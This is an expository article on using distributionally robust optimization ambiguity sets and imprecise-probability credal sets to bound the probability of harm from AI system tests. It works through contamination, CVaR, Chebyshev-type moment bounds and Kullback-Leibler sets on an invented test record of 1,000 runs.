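# Ambiguity sets from distributionally robust optimization as credal sets for bounding harm

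## Ambiguity sets, credal sets and the upper probability of harm

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. The analyst specifies a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set, and judges each decision by its largest expected loss under any distribution in the set. Imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy, also represents uncertain belief by a set of distributions instead of a single one. If the set is closed and convex, it is usually called a credal set. The two fields developed largely separately, but both compute the largest expected loss over the set. When the loss is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for any other, this is an upper probability of harm, which the true probability of harm cannot exceed if the true distribution lies in the set.

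The upper probability of harm is useful to people who test AI systems. The harm rate observed in a finite test differs from the true rate by chance, and the conditions of use rarely match those of the test. The observed rate alone doesn't account for either difference.

### Expected loss and a test record

Let $Z$ be the outcome of one random draw, $x$ a decision, and $\ell(x,Z)$ the loss. In ordinary stochastic optimization, $Z$ has a single distribution $P$, and the goal is to choose the $x$ that minimizes the expected loss $E_P[\ell(x,Z)]$.

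To bound harm, let $H$ be the unsafe set, the set of outcomes that count as harm, and let the loss be the indicator $1_H(Z)$, which equals 1 when $Z$ lies in $H$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E_P[1_H(Z)] = 1 \cdot P(H) + 0 \cdot (1 - P(H)) = P(H).$$

So an expected loss can be a probability. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) use the same substitution in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* to bring problems about the probability of an event into the general framework.

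All the calculations from here on use one test record, invented for illustration. A tester makes 1,000 independent runs of an AI system and records the safety margin of each, which is the distance from the run's conditions to the nearest point of the unsafe set. Margins above 2.0 are recorded as 2.0.

| Safety margin | Runs | Share of record | Harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.002 | yes |
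| 0.5 | 8 | 0.008 | no |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0.040 | no |
| 2.0 | 950 | 0.950 | no |

The nominal harm probability is 2/1,000, or 0.002. The eight runs at 0.5 were near misses and contribute nothing to it.

### The worst case is an upper expectation

DRO replaces the single distribution $P$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ and solves

$$\min_x \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} E_Q[\ell(x,Z)].$$

The bound depends heavily on the size of $\mathcal{A}$. Rahimian and Mehrotra point out that a set containing only the true distribution gives stochastic optimization, while a set containing every distribution on the possible outcomes gives robust optimization, where only the worst outcome counts. The second set is useless for the harm indicator because the bound is 1 whenever harm is possible.

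Now hold the decision fixed and write $f(Z)$ for its loss. In imprecise probability, the upper expectation of $f$ over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of distributions is

$$\overline{E}_{\mathcal{M}}[f] = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{M}} E_Q[f(Z)].$$

When $\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{A}$, the upper expectation is identical to the inner problem of DRO. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this identity. If we also set $f = 1_H$, the upper expectation becomes the upper probability $\overline{P}(H)$, the largest probability of harm that any member of the set assigns.

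The smallest such probability is the lower probability $\underline{P}(H)$, which equals $1 - \overline{P}(\text{not } H)$. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities can express ignorance, which a single distribution cannot. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, attribute this limitation to additivity, because if probability measures confidence, low confidence in an event forces high confidence in its complement, even when the evidence supports neither.

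The simplest ambiguity set with a formula short enough to do by hand is Huber's contamination set. Suppose that a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of use resembles the tests and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ could be anything. Each member then has the form $Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$, where $P$ is the nominal distribution and $R$ is arbitrary. Its harm probability is $(1-\varepsilon)P(H) + \varepsilon R(H)$, which is largest when $R$ puts all its mass on harm:

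$$\overline{P}(H) = (1-\varepsilon)P(H) + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R(H) = 1$, the upper probability of harm for the test record is 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.01198. The lower probability, with $R(H) = 0$, is 0.00198. The upper probability is about six times the nominal 0.002, and 0.01 of it comes from $\varepsilon$. A record with no harmful runs would still give an upper probability of 0.01.

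For a general loss, the last term is $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible loss, so an unbounded loss makes the worst case infinite. Chen and colleagues designed their sets to avoid this, and *Conformal-DRO* (2026), which builds ambiguity sets by conformal prediction, has to rule out the same case by assumption. The harm indicator never exceeds 1, so a bound on it cannot be infinite, though it can be uninformative.

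### Why the closed convex hull gives the same answer

Analysts often start from sets that are neither convex nor closed. Suppose two engineers have rival models of a system, one giving a harm probability of 0.001 and the other 0.01. The set of these two distributions is not a credal set, because it leaves out their mixtures. Does adding the mixtures change the worst case?

It does not. Take $Q = \lambda Q_1 + (1-\lambda) Q_2$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Expectation is linear in the distribution, so

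$$E_Q[f] = \lambda E_{Q_1}[f] + (1-\lambda) E_{Q_2}[f] \le \max\{E_{Q_1}[f],\, E_{Q_2}[f]\}.$$

A mixture of distributions never gives a higher probability of harm than the worst distribution in it, so adding mixtures to the set leaves the engineers' upper probability of harm at 0.01. The upper probability also stays the same for every other decision $x$, so the best decision does not change.

The argument requires the quantity of interest to be linear in the distribution. The probability of exactly one harm in two independent runs, $2p(1-p)$, is not linear in $p$, the probability of harm per run. It is 0.18 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, but the convex hull also includes every value in between, and the maximum rises to 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. An analyst interested in several runs together should therefore define the set, and take its hull, over joint distributions of those runs, where the quantity of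 interest is again an expectation.

Closing the set, which means adding the limits of sequences of its distributions, takes more care. With finitely many outcomes, as in the four-valued test record, it leaves every upper expectation unchanged. With continuous outcomes, the effect depends on the kind of limit. The usual kind is weak convergence, under which the expectations of bounded continuous functions converge, and some standard ambiguity sets are not closed in this sense. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of all distributions on the non-negative numbers with mean 1. The distribution that puts probability $1/(i+1)$ on the value $i+1$ and the rest on 0 has mean 1 for every $i$, but as $i$ grows these distributions converge weakly to a point mass at 0, whose mean is 0.

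Closing a set of distributions under weak convergence can raise the upper probability of harm, because the harm indicator is not continuous. Suppose the set contains the distributions that put a run's margin at exactly 1, at 1/2, at 1/3, and so on. None of them assigns any probability to a margin of 0, which counts as harm, so the upper probability of harm over the set is 0. Their weak limit puts the margin at 0 for certain, so the upper probability over the closed set is 1. Closing the set in total variation, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, avoids this jump. Keeping the weak closure gives a larger but still valid bound, because the closed set contains the original one.

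Conversely, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that on a finite outcome space, the lower expectations of all functions together determine a credal set uniquely. Upper expectations carry the same information, with the signs reversed. The harm bounds alone generally do not determine the set. Fröhlich and Williamson observe in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (2022) that upper probabilities of events need not fix the upper expectations of other losses. So a developer who publishes only an upper probability of harm has not also published a bound on the average cost of damage.

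### Belief and confidence

Ambiguity sets and credal sets use the same arithmetic but can mean different things. In the tradition of Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, a credal set represents someone's belief, which Walley's theory ties to prices. *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) describes an upper prevision, Walley's term for an upper expectation, as the infimum of the prices at which a person would sell. Someone who holds the contamination set above would sell a ticket that pays 1 in the event of harm for anything over 0.01198, would buy it for anything under 0.00198, and need not trade in between.

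Such a set need not come from data. Fröhlich and Williamson discuss Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person who knows only this can hold a credal set that includes every composition before drawing any balls.

New information changes a belief set by conditioning: the holder applies Bayes' rule to every member. Suppose an alarm shows that a run's margin is 1.0 or less. Under the nominal distribution 0.05 of runs meet that description and 0.002 are harmful, so the probability of harm given the alarm is 0.04. Under the worst member of the contamination set it is

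$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.002 + 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01} = \frac{0.01198}{0.0595} \approx 0.20.$$

One per cent of contamination adds about one percentage point to the upper probability before the alarm, and sixteen points after it.

A data-driven ambiguity set usually has a different origin. The analyst knows that the test record doesn't match the true distribution exactly, and draws a set around it wide enough to contain the true distribution with probability 0.95, say. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity". The underlying problem is ordinary risk, with a single true distribution, and the analyst adds the ambiguity artificially because the sample is imperfect. The set is a confidence region, so the 0.95 describes the procedure. If the analyst repeated the whole exercise of 1,000 runs many times, at least 95% of the resulting sets would contain the true distribution.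 When further runs come in, the analyst computes a new set from the longer record and does not condition the old one.

A bound of this kind involves two probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the drawing of the test record, the probability of harm in a fresh run is at most $u$. Quoting $u$ without $\delta$ is a mistake. With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that the set misses the true distribution is 25 times the nominal harm probability in the test record. A miss is not itself a harm, but after a miss the true harm probability may exceed $u$, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. The guarantee also doesn't imply a 95% chance that this particular system has a harm probability below $u$, because that is a claim of belief and requires a prior.

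Some sets allow both readings. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, start from the relative likelihood of a model, meaning the probability it gives the training data divided by the probability under the best-fitting model. Models whose relative likelihood is at least some level $\alpha$ count as plausible, and their predictions supply the bounds of the credal set. By Wilks' theorem, a standard large-sample result, the same region of models is approximately a confidence region. The level $\alpha$ is not the confidence level, though. For a single unknown probability, 95% confidence corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.15. (In practice Löhr and colleagues use a cheaper local approximation for neural networks, to which the theorem does not directly apply.)

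### Coherent risk measures and CVaR

Finance reached the same object from another direction. In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath asked what conditions a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. Stated for losses, their conditions are these:

- Adding a sure loss of $c$ raises the risk by exactly $c$.
- Multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
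- If one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as large.
- The risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

A measure that meets all four conditions is coherent. Every upper expectation is coherent, and it meets the last condition because the expectation of a sum uses one distribution for all the terms, while separate suprema may each use a different one. More surprisingly, under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Pelessoni and Vicig proved for bounded quantities that the coherent risk measures are the coherent upper previsions of Walley's theory, up to a change of sign and discounting, and that no reference distribution is necessary. The representation was not wholly new in 1999, since *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) traces a version for finitely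 many outcomes to Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics.

Coherence implies that the upper probability of at least one of two harms occurring is at most the sum of their separate upper probabilities, so an assessor can bound harms one at a time and add the bounds. Value-at-risk, the loss level that a position exceeds with at most a stated probability, lacks this property. For example, if six systems each cause harm with probability 0.002 and their harms never coincide, each has a value-at-risk of zero harms at the 1% level, since 0.002 is below 0.01. Together they cause harm with probability 0.012, so their joint value-at-risk is one harm, although their separate values sum to zero.

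Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does not have this defect. CVaR at level $\tau$ is the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. Löhr and colleagues also give its dual form, the largest expected loss over all distributions whose density relative to $P$ is at most $1/\tau$. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the version for a finite record, in which an outcome with probability $p_i$ may receive any new probability $q_i$ up to $p_i/\tau$, as long as the new probabilities sum to 1.

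On the test record with $\tau = 0.05$, each run starts with weight 0.001 and the cap is 0.02. The worst-case distribution gives 0.02 to each of the 50 runs with margins of 1.0 or less and nothing to the other 950. The two harmful runs have a combined weight of 0.04, which is the upper probability of harm. In general, this probability is $P(H)/\tau$, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. A graded loss works the same way. If the loss is 2 minus the margin, its mean over the record is 0.056 and its CVaR at 5% is (2 × 2 + 8 × 1.5 + 40 × 1)/50 = 1.12.

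The value 0.04 bounds harm in deployment only if someone can argue that deployment will make no kind of run more than 20 times as frequent as it was in testing. This must be argued separately, because it does not follow from the mathematics. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) distinguishes risk-averse analysis, which takes a reference distribution as given and reweights it, from DRO, which constructs a set because the true distribution is unknown. People usually choose $\tau$ to express how much they dislike bad tails, which is not evidence about the true distribution. Löhr and colleagues similarly object that the set around an estimate offers no protection if the true distribution lies outside it. Reweighting also cannot create outcomes that the record lacks, so a record without harmful runs has a CVaR of harm of exactly 0 for every $\tau$.

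### How the fields developed

Herbert Scarf was arguably the first to take the DRO approach, according to Rahimian and Mehrotra. In 1958 he asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Huber introduced the contamination model in 1964 for statisticians working with outliers, and Kuhn and colleagues credit his 1981 book with the term "distributional robustness". In philosophy and the foundations of statistics, Levi's 1980 work helped establish sets of probability functions as representations of belief, and Walley's 1991 book gave the general theory of coherent previsions. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published maxmin expected utility, a theory of choice in which a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues cite this theory as a theoretical underpinning of DRO.

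The name "distributionally robust optimization" became standard after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it in a 2010 paper. Most early work defined the ambiguity set by fixing moments such as the mean and variance. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include some that ample data would rule out. During the 2010s researchers turned to sets of all distributions within some radius of a nominal one, measured by a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler or by the Wasserstein distance. The radius can shrink as data accumulate.

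### Choices that come before any computation

Three modelling choices can move a harm bound by more than the choice of ambiguity set does.

The analyst must first decide what counts as one random draw. In the test record it is a run. Suppose a day of use consists of 100 runs. If they are independent, the nominal probability of at least one harm in a day is $1 - 0.998^{100}$, about 0.18. With the contamination bound of 0.01198 per run, it is about 0.70. Without independence, the sum rule gives a bound of 100 × 0.01198, which exceeds 1 and so is not useful. A set of distributions for single runs places no restriction on whether runs fail together. An analyst concerned about common failures, such as a faulty update that affects every run that day, should therefore treat the day or the whole deployment as the draw. This reduces the sample size, because 1,000 runs spread over ten days make only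 ten draws.

The choice of unsafe set also matters. The nominal probability of harm rises from 0.002 to 0.01 if a margin of 0.5 counts as harm, and to 0.05 if a margin of 1.0 does. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability almost as much as 1% contamination did. The analyst should fix the threshold before looking at the record, because the eight near misses make it tempting to set it just below them. An indicator treats a scratch and a death alike, so a graded loss is better when harms differ greatly in severity.

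The last choice is the nominal distribution. Chen and colleagues list three ways to build it from data: use the empirical distribution, which is the record itself; fit a parametric model to the record; or use a Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages a model over the posterior. A simulator is a fourth option. For the harm probability alone, 2 harmful runs in 1,000 give an empirical estimate of 0.002 and a Bayesian estimate, with a uniform prior, of (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.003. The difference matters most when the record contains no harmful runs. With none in 1,000, the empirical estimate is 0 and the Bayesian one is about 0.001, so an ambiguity set that can only reweight its nominal distribution gives a bound of 0 with the empirical distribution and a positive bound with the Bayesian one.

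## Bounding harm from means and variances

An outside assessor often has less to work with than a full test record. A developer may publish the average safety margin and its standard deviation but keep the individual runs private. A moment ambiguity set suits this situation, because it contains every distribution that agrees with the published averages. Kuhn and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{Q : E_Q[f(Z)] \in F\},$$

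where $f$ lists the quantities to average, such as $Z$ and $Z^2$, and $F$ is the set of values those averages may take. In their view the version with a fixed mean and variance is appropriate when the analyst knows the first two moments and nothing about the higher ones.

Expectations are linear in the distribution, so a moment set is convex whenever $F$ is. A convex moment set is also closed, and therefore a credal set, if $F$ is closed, $f$ is continuous and the margin has a bounded range, such as 0 to 2 in the test record. Variance is not linear, so fixing it alone can give a set that is not convex. For example, two point masses at different places each have variance 0, but their mixture does not. Fixing both the mean and the average of $Z^2$ keeps the set convex.

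### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

Let $Z$ be the safety margin of a run, with mean $m > 0$ and variance $s^2$, and let harm be the event $Z \le 0$. Pick any $a > 0$ and consider the parabola $(z-a)^2/a^2$. It is never negative, it equals 1 at $z = 0$, and it exceeds 1 for every negative $z$. It therefore lies on or above the harm indicator everywhere, and its expectation is at least the probability of harm:

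$$P(Z \le 0) \;\le\; \frac{E[(Z-a)^2]}{a^2} = \frac{s^2 + (m-a)^2}{a^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $a = m + s^2/m$, which gives

$$P(Z \le 0) \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound, also called Cantelli's inequality. It is the best bound possible from a mean and a variance alone, because one distribution attains it. That distribution puts probability $p = s^2/(s^2+m^2)$ on a margin of 0 and the rest on a margin of $a$, the two points where the parabola touches the indicator. Its mean is $(1-p)a = m$ and its variance is $p(1-p)a^2 = s^2$, so it belongs to the ambiguity set.

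The test record has mean 1.944 and variance 0.0629, so the upper probability of harm is 0.0629/(0.0629 + 3.7791), or 0.0164, about eight times the nominal 0.002. The worst-case distribution puts 1.64% of runs at a margin of 0 and the rest at 1.976. Both values lie between 0 and 2, so knowing the range of the margin doesn't improve the bound. The lower probability is 0, since a distribution on the two margins 0.82 and 2 can have the same mean and variance without any harm.

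With the mean and the range alone, the assessor can use Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $\mu/c$. The shortfall $2 - Z$ has mean 0.056 and reaches 2 only when there is harm, so the bound on the probability of harm is 0.056/2 = 0.028. Adding the variance lowers the bound to 0.0164.

The eight near misses at 0.5 do affect this bound, because they account for about 27% of the variance, while the two harmful runs account for only 12%. If those two runs had ended with margins of 2.0 instead, the bound would still be 0.0144, but the CVaR of harm would be 0. The bound is therefore useful when harm is too rare to appear in the record, but it is nearly the same for a system that caused harm in testing and for one that did not.

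### Several margins and several limits

Finding the worst-case distribution is a linear program, an optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities, the moments give the constraints, and the objective is the probability of harm. If the margin could take only the four recorded values, there would be four unknowns, and the solution would put probability 0.005 on a margin of 0, none on 0.5, 0.046 on 1.0 and 0.949 on 2.0. The upper probability of harm would be 0.005, less than a third of the Cantelli bound. But this result assumes that a margin of 1.976 is impossible, and the coarse recording is no evidence for that. A real margin varies continuously, so the linear program has infinitely many unknowns.

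Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, credit the mathematician Keiiti Isii with the standard way to avoid searching over distributions. The analyst instead searches for a function of the form $c_0 + \sum_i c_i f_i(z)$ that lies on or above the harm indicator at every outcome and has the smallest possible expectation. The parabola in the Cantelli derivation is one such function. The new problem has finitely many unknowns, the coefficients, but one constraint for every possible outcome. Under mild conditions, it has the same optimal value as the search over distributions.

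In general, the infinitely many constraints make this problem very hard to solve. With means and covariances, however, the function is quadratic, and a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when the matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. One such condition can replace infinitely many constraints. A problem with a linear objective and matrix conditions of this kind is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

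Vandenberghe and his co-authors use this for a system described by many quantities, with known means and covariances, that is safe only while several linear or quadratic inequalities all hold. Their program returns the exact upper probability that at least one inequality fails, and a worst-case distribution. In their two-dimensional example, with five inequalities, the system stays safe with probability at least 0.3992, so the upper probability of a violation is 0.6008. The worst-case distribution has six points, one inside the safe region and five on its boundary. An assessor could instead apply Cantelli's bound to each inequality and add the results. The sum is a valid upper bound, but it ignores the correlations and is never smaller than the program's result.

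### Adding knowledge of the shape

The margins of a real system are unlikely to take exactly two values. Vandenberghe and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case distribution will often be unrealistic and the bound too conservative, and they suggest unimodality and higher moments as remedies.

A unimodal distribution has a density that rises to a single peak and then falls. It may have at most one atom, meaning a single value with positive probability, and only at the peak. *One Hundred Probability and Statistics Inequalities* (2021) gives the Vysochanskii–Petunin inequality for such distributions. For any centre $a$,

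$$P(|Z - a| > \epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{4\,E[(Z-a)^2]}{9\,\epsilon^2},$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is at least about 1.63 times the root-mean-square distance of $Z$ from $a$. Setting $\epsilon = a$ and choosing $a$ as before multiplies the Cantelli bound by 4/9. With the mean and variance of the test record, 0.0164 becomes 0.0073. Isolated points no longer attain the sharp bounds. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) finds that mixtures of at most three uniform distributions do, some of which may shrink to a point. For several dimensions, Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn, in *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming*, again use semidefinite programs.

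The safety margin in the test record is a distance, so it is never negative and equals 0 in every harmful run. Any positive probability of harm is then an atom at 0, away from the peak near 2, so assuming unimodality would rule harm out instead of bounding it. To get a bound, the tester would have to record a signed margin, which is negative inside the unsafe set, and 0.0073 would apply only if the signed margin had the same mean and variance.

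A bound on the kurtosis does not have this difficulty. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, work out exactly how much it helps. If harm lies $t > 1$ standard deviations from the mean and the kurtosis is at most $\kappa$, the upper probability is

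$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{(t^2-1)^2 + \kappa - 1},$$

as long as $\kappa$ is below $t^2 - 1 + 1/t^2$. That threshold is the kurtosis of Cantelli's own two-point distribution. Above it the two-point distribution satisfies the extra constraint, and the kurtosis bound is worthless.

In the test record $t$ is 7.75 and the kurtosis is 24.1, well under the threshold of 59.1. The upper probability falls to 0.0066. However, a published kurtosis depends heavily on a few extreme runs. Here the two harmful runs account for 30% of the fourth moment, so one more or one fewer harmful run would shift the kurtosis noticeably.

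### When the moments are estimates

The calculations so far treat the mean and variance as known, but a test record only provides estimates of them. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, give the mean and covariance their own confidence regions. With sample mean $\hat\mu$ and sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, their set contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

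$$(E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1,$$

$$E_Q[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma.$$

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the sample mean. For a single margin, the true mean must lie within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ sample standard deviations of the sample mean. The second condition limits the spread about the sample mean in every direction to $\gamma_2$ times the sample variance in that direction. Because the spread is measured about the fixed point $\hat\mu$, this condition is linear in $Q$ and the set stays convex.

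Kuhn and colleagues state that, for independent samples, one can choose $\gamma_1 \ge 0$ and $\gamma_2 \ge 1$ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

For one margin, Cantelli's formula is enough to compute the worst case. This example uses $\gamma_1 = 0.01$ and $\gamma_2 = 1.5$, which are illustrative and not derived from a confidence level. The mean can fall by a tenth of a standard deviation, to 1.919, and the variance about that lower mean can reach 0.0937. The upper probability of harm is then 0.0937/(0.0937 + 3.6823), or 0.0248, about 50% higher than before.

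### Why more data does not close the gap

As runs accumulate, $\gamma_1$ can shrink towards 0 and $\gamma_2$ towards 1. If a million runs came out in the same proportions as the first thousand, the tester would know that the true harm probability is very close to 0.002. But the moment bound would fall from 0.0248 to no lower than 0.0164, because the set would still contain the two-point distribution on 0 and 1.976, which is inconsistent with the million runs. In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) object to moment sets mainly because more data refines the moment estimates but never shrinks the set to a single distribution, whereas a set with a radius can shrink to one.

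The gap is widest for very rare harms. For each added assumption, the table gives the upper probability of harm, calculated from the mean and variance of the test record, and the distance from harm needed to certify a probability of one in a million.

| Assumption added to the mean and variance | Upper probability of harm | Standard deviations needed for one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0164 | 1,000 |
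| Unimodal signed margin | 0.0073 | 667 |
| Kurtosis at most 24.1 | 0.0066 | 69 |
| Normal distribution | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.8 |

If only the mean and variance are known, the mean must be about 1,000 standard deviations from harm to bound its probability at one in a million. Since the recorded margin cannot exceed 2.0, its standard deviation could be at most 0.002. Hardly any real record would meet this condition. If 999 runs out of 1,000 had a margin of 2.0 and the last had a margin of 1.0, no run would have caused harm or come very close to it, but the bound would already be 0.00025, which is 250 times too high.

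The bound requires 1,000 standard deviations, where a normal distribution requires 4.8, because it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. In the last row of the table, a normal distribution with the record's mean and variance gives a harm probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, yet two of the thousand runs caused harm. Normality is therefore badly wrong for this system, and an assessor with only the mean and variance could not have discovered that. Anyone who wants to use 4.8 standard deviations instead has to justify assuming normality far out in the tail, where there are usually no data to check it against.

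The reply is much weaker for a tester who has the individual runs, because a moment set discards everything in them except the mean and variance. The loss even depends on how the margin is recorded. Capping every margin at 1.0 instead of 2.0 leaves the harmful runs unchanged, but the mean becomes 0.994, the variance 0.0040 and the Cantelli bound 0.0040, about a quarter of what it was. With a cap of 0.5, only two values remain and the bound is exactly 0.002, the nominal harm probability. Lower caps tighten the bound because they remove variation among safe runs, and that variation carries no information about harm. An assessor who must rely on published summaries should therefore ask for the share of harmful runs as well as the average margin.

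## Bounding harm with a Kullback-Leibler set

A tester who has the individual runs can use all of them by putting the record itself at the centre of the ambiguity set and admitting every distribution close enough to it. The most popular measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, put its popularity down to how easy the worst case is to compute. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ under the nominal distribution $P$ and $q_i$ under another distribution $Q$, then

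$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

with natural logarithms and $0\log 0 = 0$. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.

The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le r$. It is closed and convex, and therefore a credal set. The examples below mostly use a radius of $r = 0.01$. If runs are drawn from a $Q$ at exactly that radius, each run adds 0.01 on average to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of $Q$ over $P$. Since $\log 20 \approx 3$, it takes about 300 runs to favour $Q$ by a factor of 20.

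KL is one of the φ-divergences, which have the form $\sum_i p_i\,\varphi(q_i/p_i)$ for a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1) = 0$. For KL, $\varphi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$. All φ-divergences compare the two distributions outcome by outcome, so their values don't depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

### The dual formula

The upper expectation of a loss $f$ is a maximum over all distributions in the set, but it reduces to a minimum over a single number. Pick any $\alpha > 0$ and reweight the nominal distribution exponentially by loss, so that outcome $i$ has probability

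$$p_i^{\alpha} = \frac{p_i\, e^{f_i/\alpha}}{E_P[e^{f/\alpha}]}.$$

Call this distribution $P^\alpha$. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^\alpha) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) - \frac{E_Q[f]}{\alpha} + \log E_P[e^{f/\alpha}].$$

The left side is never negative. Rearranging, and using $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le r$, we get $E_Q[f] \le \alpha r + \alpha \log E_P[e^{f/\alpha}]$ for every $Q$ in the set. Each $\alpha$ gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is exact:

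$$\overline{E}[f] = \inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\alpha r + \alpha \log E_P\!\left[e^{f/\alpha}\right]\right\}.$$

The bound is exact because the inequality becomes an equality when $Q = P^\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is chosen so that $P^\alpha$ lies at radius $r$. If $r$ is so large that no $\alpha$ achieves this, the worst-case distribution puts all its mass on the largest loss. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same formula by Lagrangian duality for both discrete and continuous distributions. When the analyst must also choose a decision, *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) turns the problem into a conic program that a solver can handle directly.

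The worst-case distribution multiplies each run's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that run's loss. The factors for the test record at $r = 0.01$ are listed below, first for the harm indicator and then for the graded loss (2 minus the margin).

| Safety margin | Runs | Factor, harm indicator | Factor, graded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 5.56 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
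| 1.0 | 40 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| 2.0 | 950 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The upper expectation of the graded loss is 0.095, against a nominal mean of 0.056. The worst-case distribution for this loss gives harm a probability of only 0.0049, because part of the allowed divergence goes toward making near misses more likely. An assessor who wants to bound the probability of harm therefore has to compute the upper expectation of the harm indicator, rather than use the worst-case distribution for another loss.

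### When the bound is infinite

The dual formula needs $E_P[e^{f/\alpha}]$ to be finite for at least one $\alpha$. Hu and Hong show that the upper expectation is finite if and only if this condition holds. If the loss has a heavy right tail under $P$, the upper expectation is infinite at every positive radius.

The reason is that moving probability into a heavy tail adds very little divergence. If we move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the outcomes with losses above $t$, keeping their relative proportions, the divergence is at most $\varepsilon \log(1/P(f>t))$, and the moved fraction contributes at least $\varepsilon t$ to the expected loss. For example, suppose the cost of damage exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$, so that its mean is 2. With $r = 0.01$ and $t$ equal to a million, the set allows $\varepsilon = 0.00036$, which contributes more than 360.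 With $t$ equal to a billion, the contribution is more than 240,000. For an exponential tail, $\log(1/P(f>t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the contribution stays bounded. The upper expectation of a normal loss is also finite. By Hu and Hong's formula, it is $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations above the mean, or 0.14 standard deviations at $r = 0.01$.

A bound computed from a test record is always finite, because the record has a largest loss. This offers little assurance if the true losses are heavy-tailed, since the bound then depends on the worst accident that happened to occur in testing.

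### One equation for a harm event

For the harm indicator, it only matters how much probability $Q$ gives to harm in total. Changing the proportions among the harmful runs, or among the safe ones, uses up divergence and gains nothing. The worst-case distribution therefore multiplies all harmful runs by one factor and all safe runs by another, as in the table above. With $p = P(H)$ and $q = Q(H)$, the upper probability of harm is the solution above $p$ of

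$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r.$$

The left side increases with $q$ from $p$ up to 1, so bisection finds the root. With $p = 0.002$ and $r = 0.01$, the root is 0.0111, between five and six times the nominal probability. The lower probability is 0, because a distribution with no harmful runs has a divergence of only 0.002 from the nominal one. As Hu and Hong point out, the upper probability reaches 1 once $r \ge \log(1/p)$, which is 6.2 for this record.

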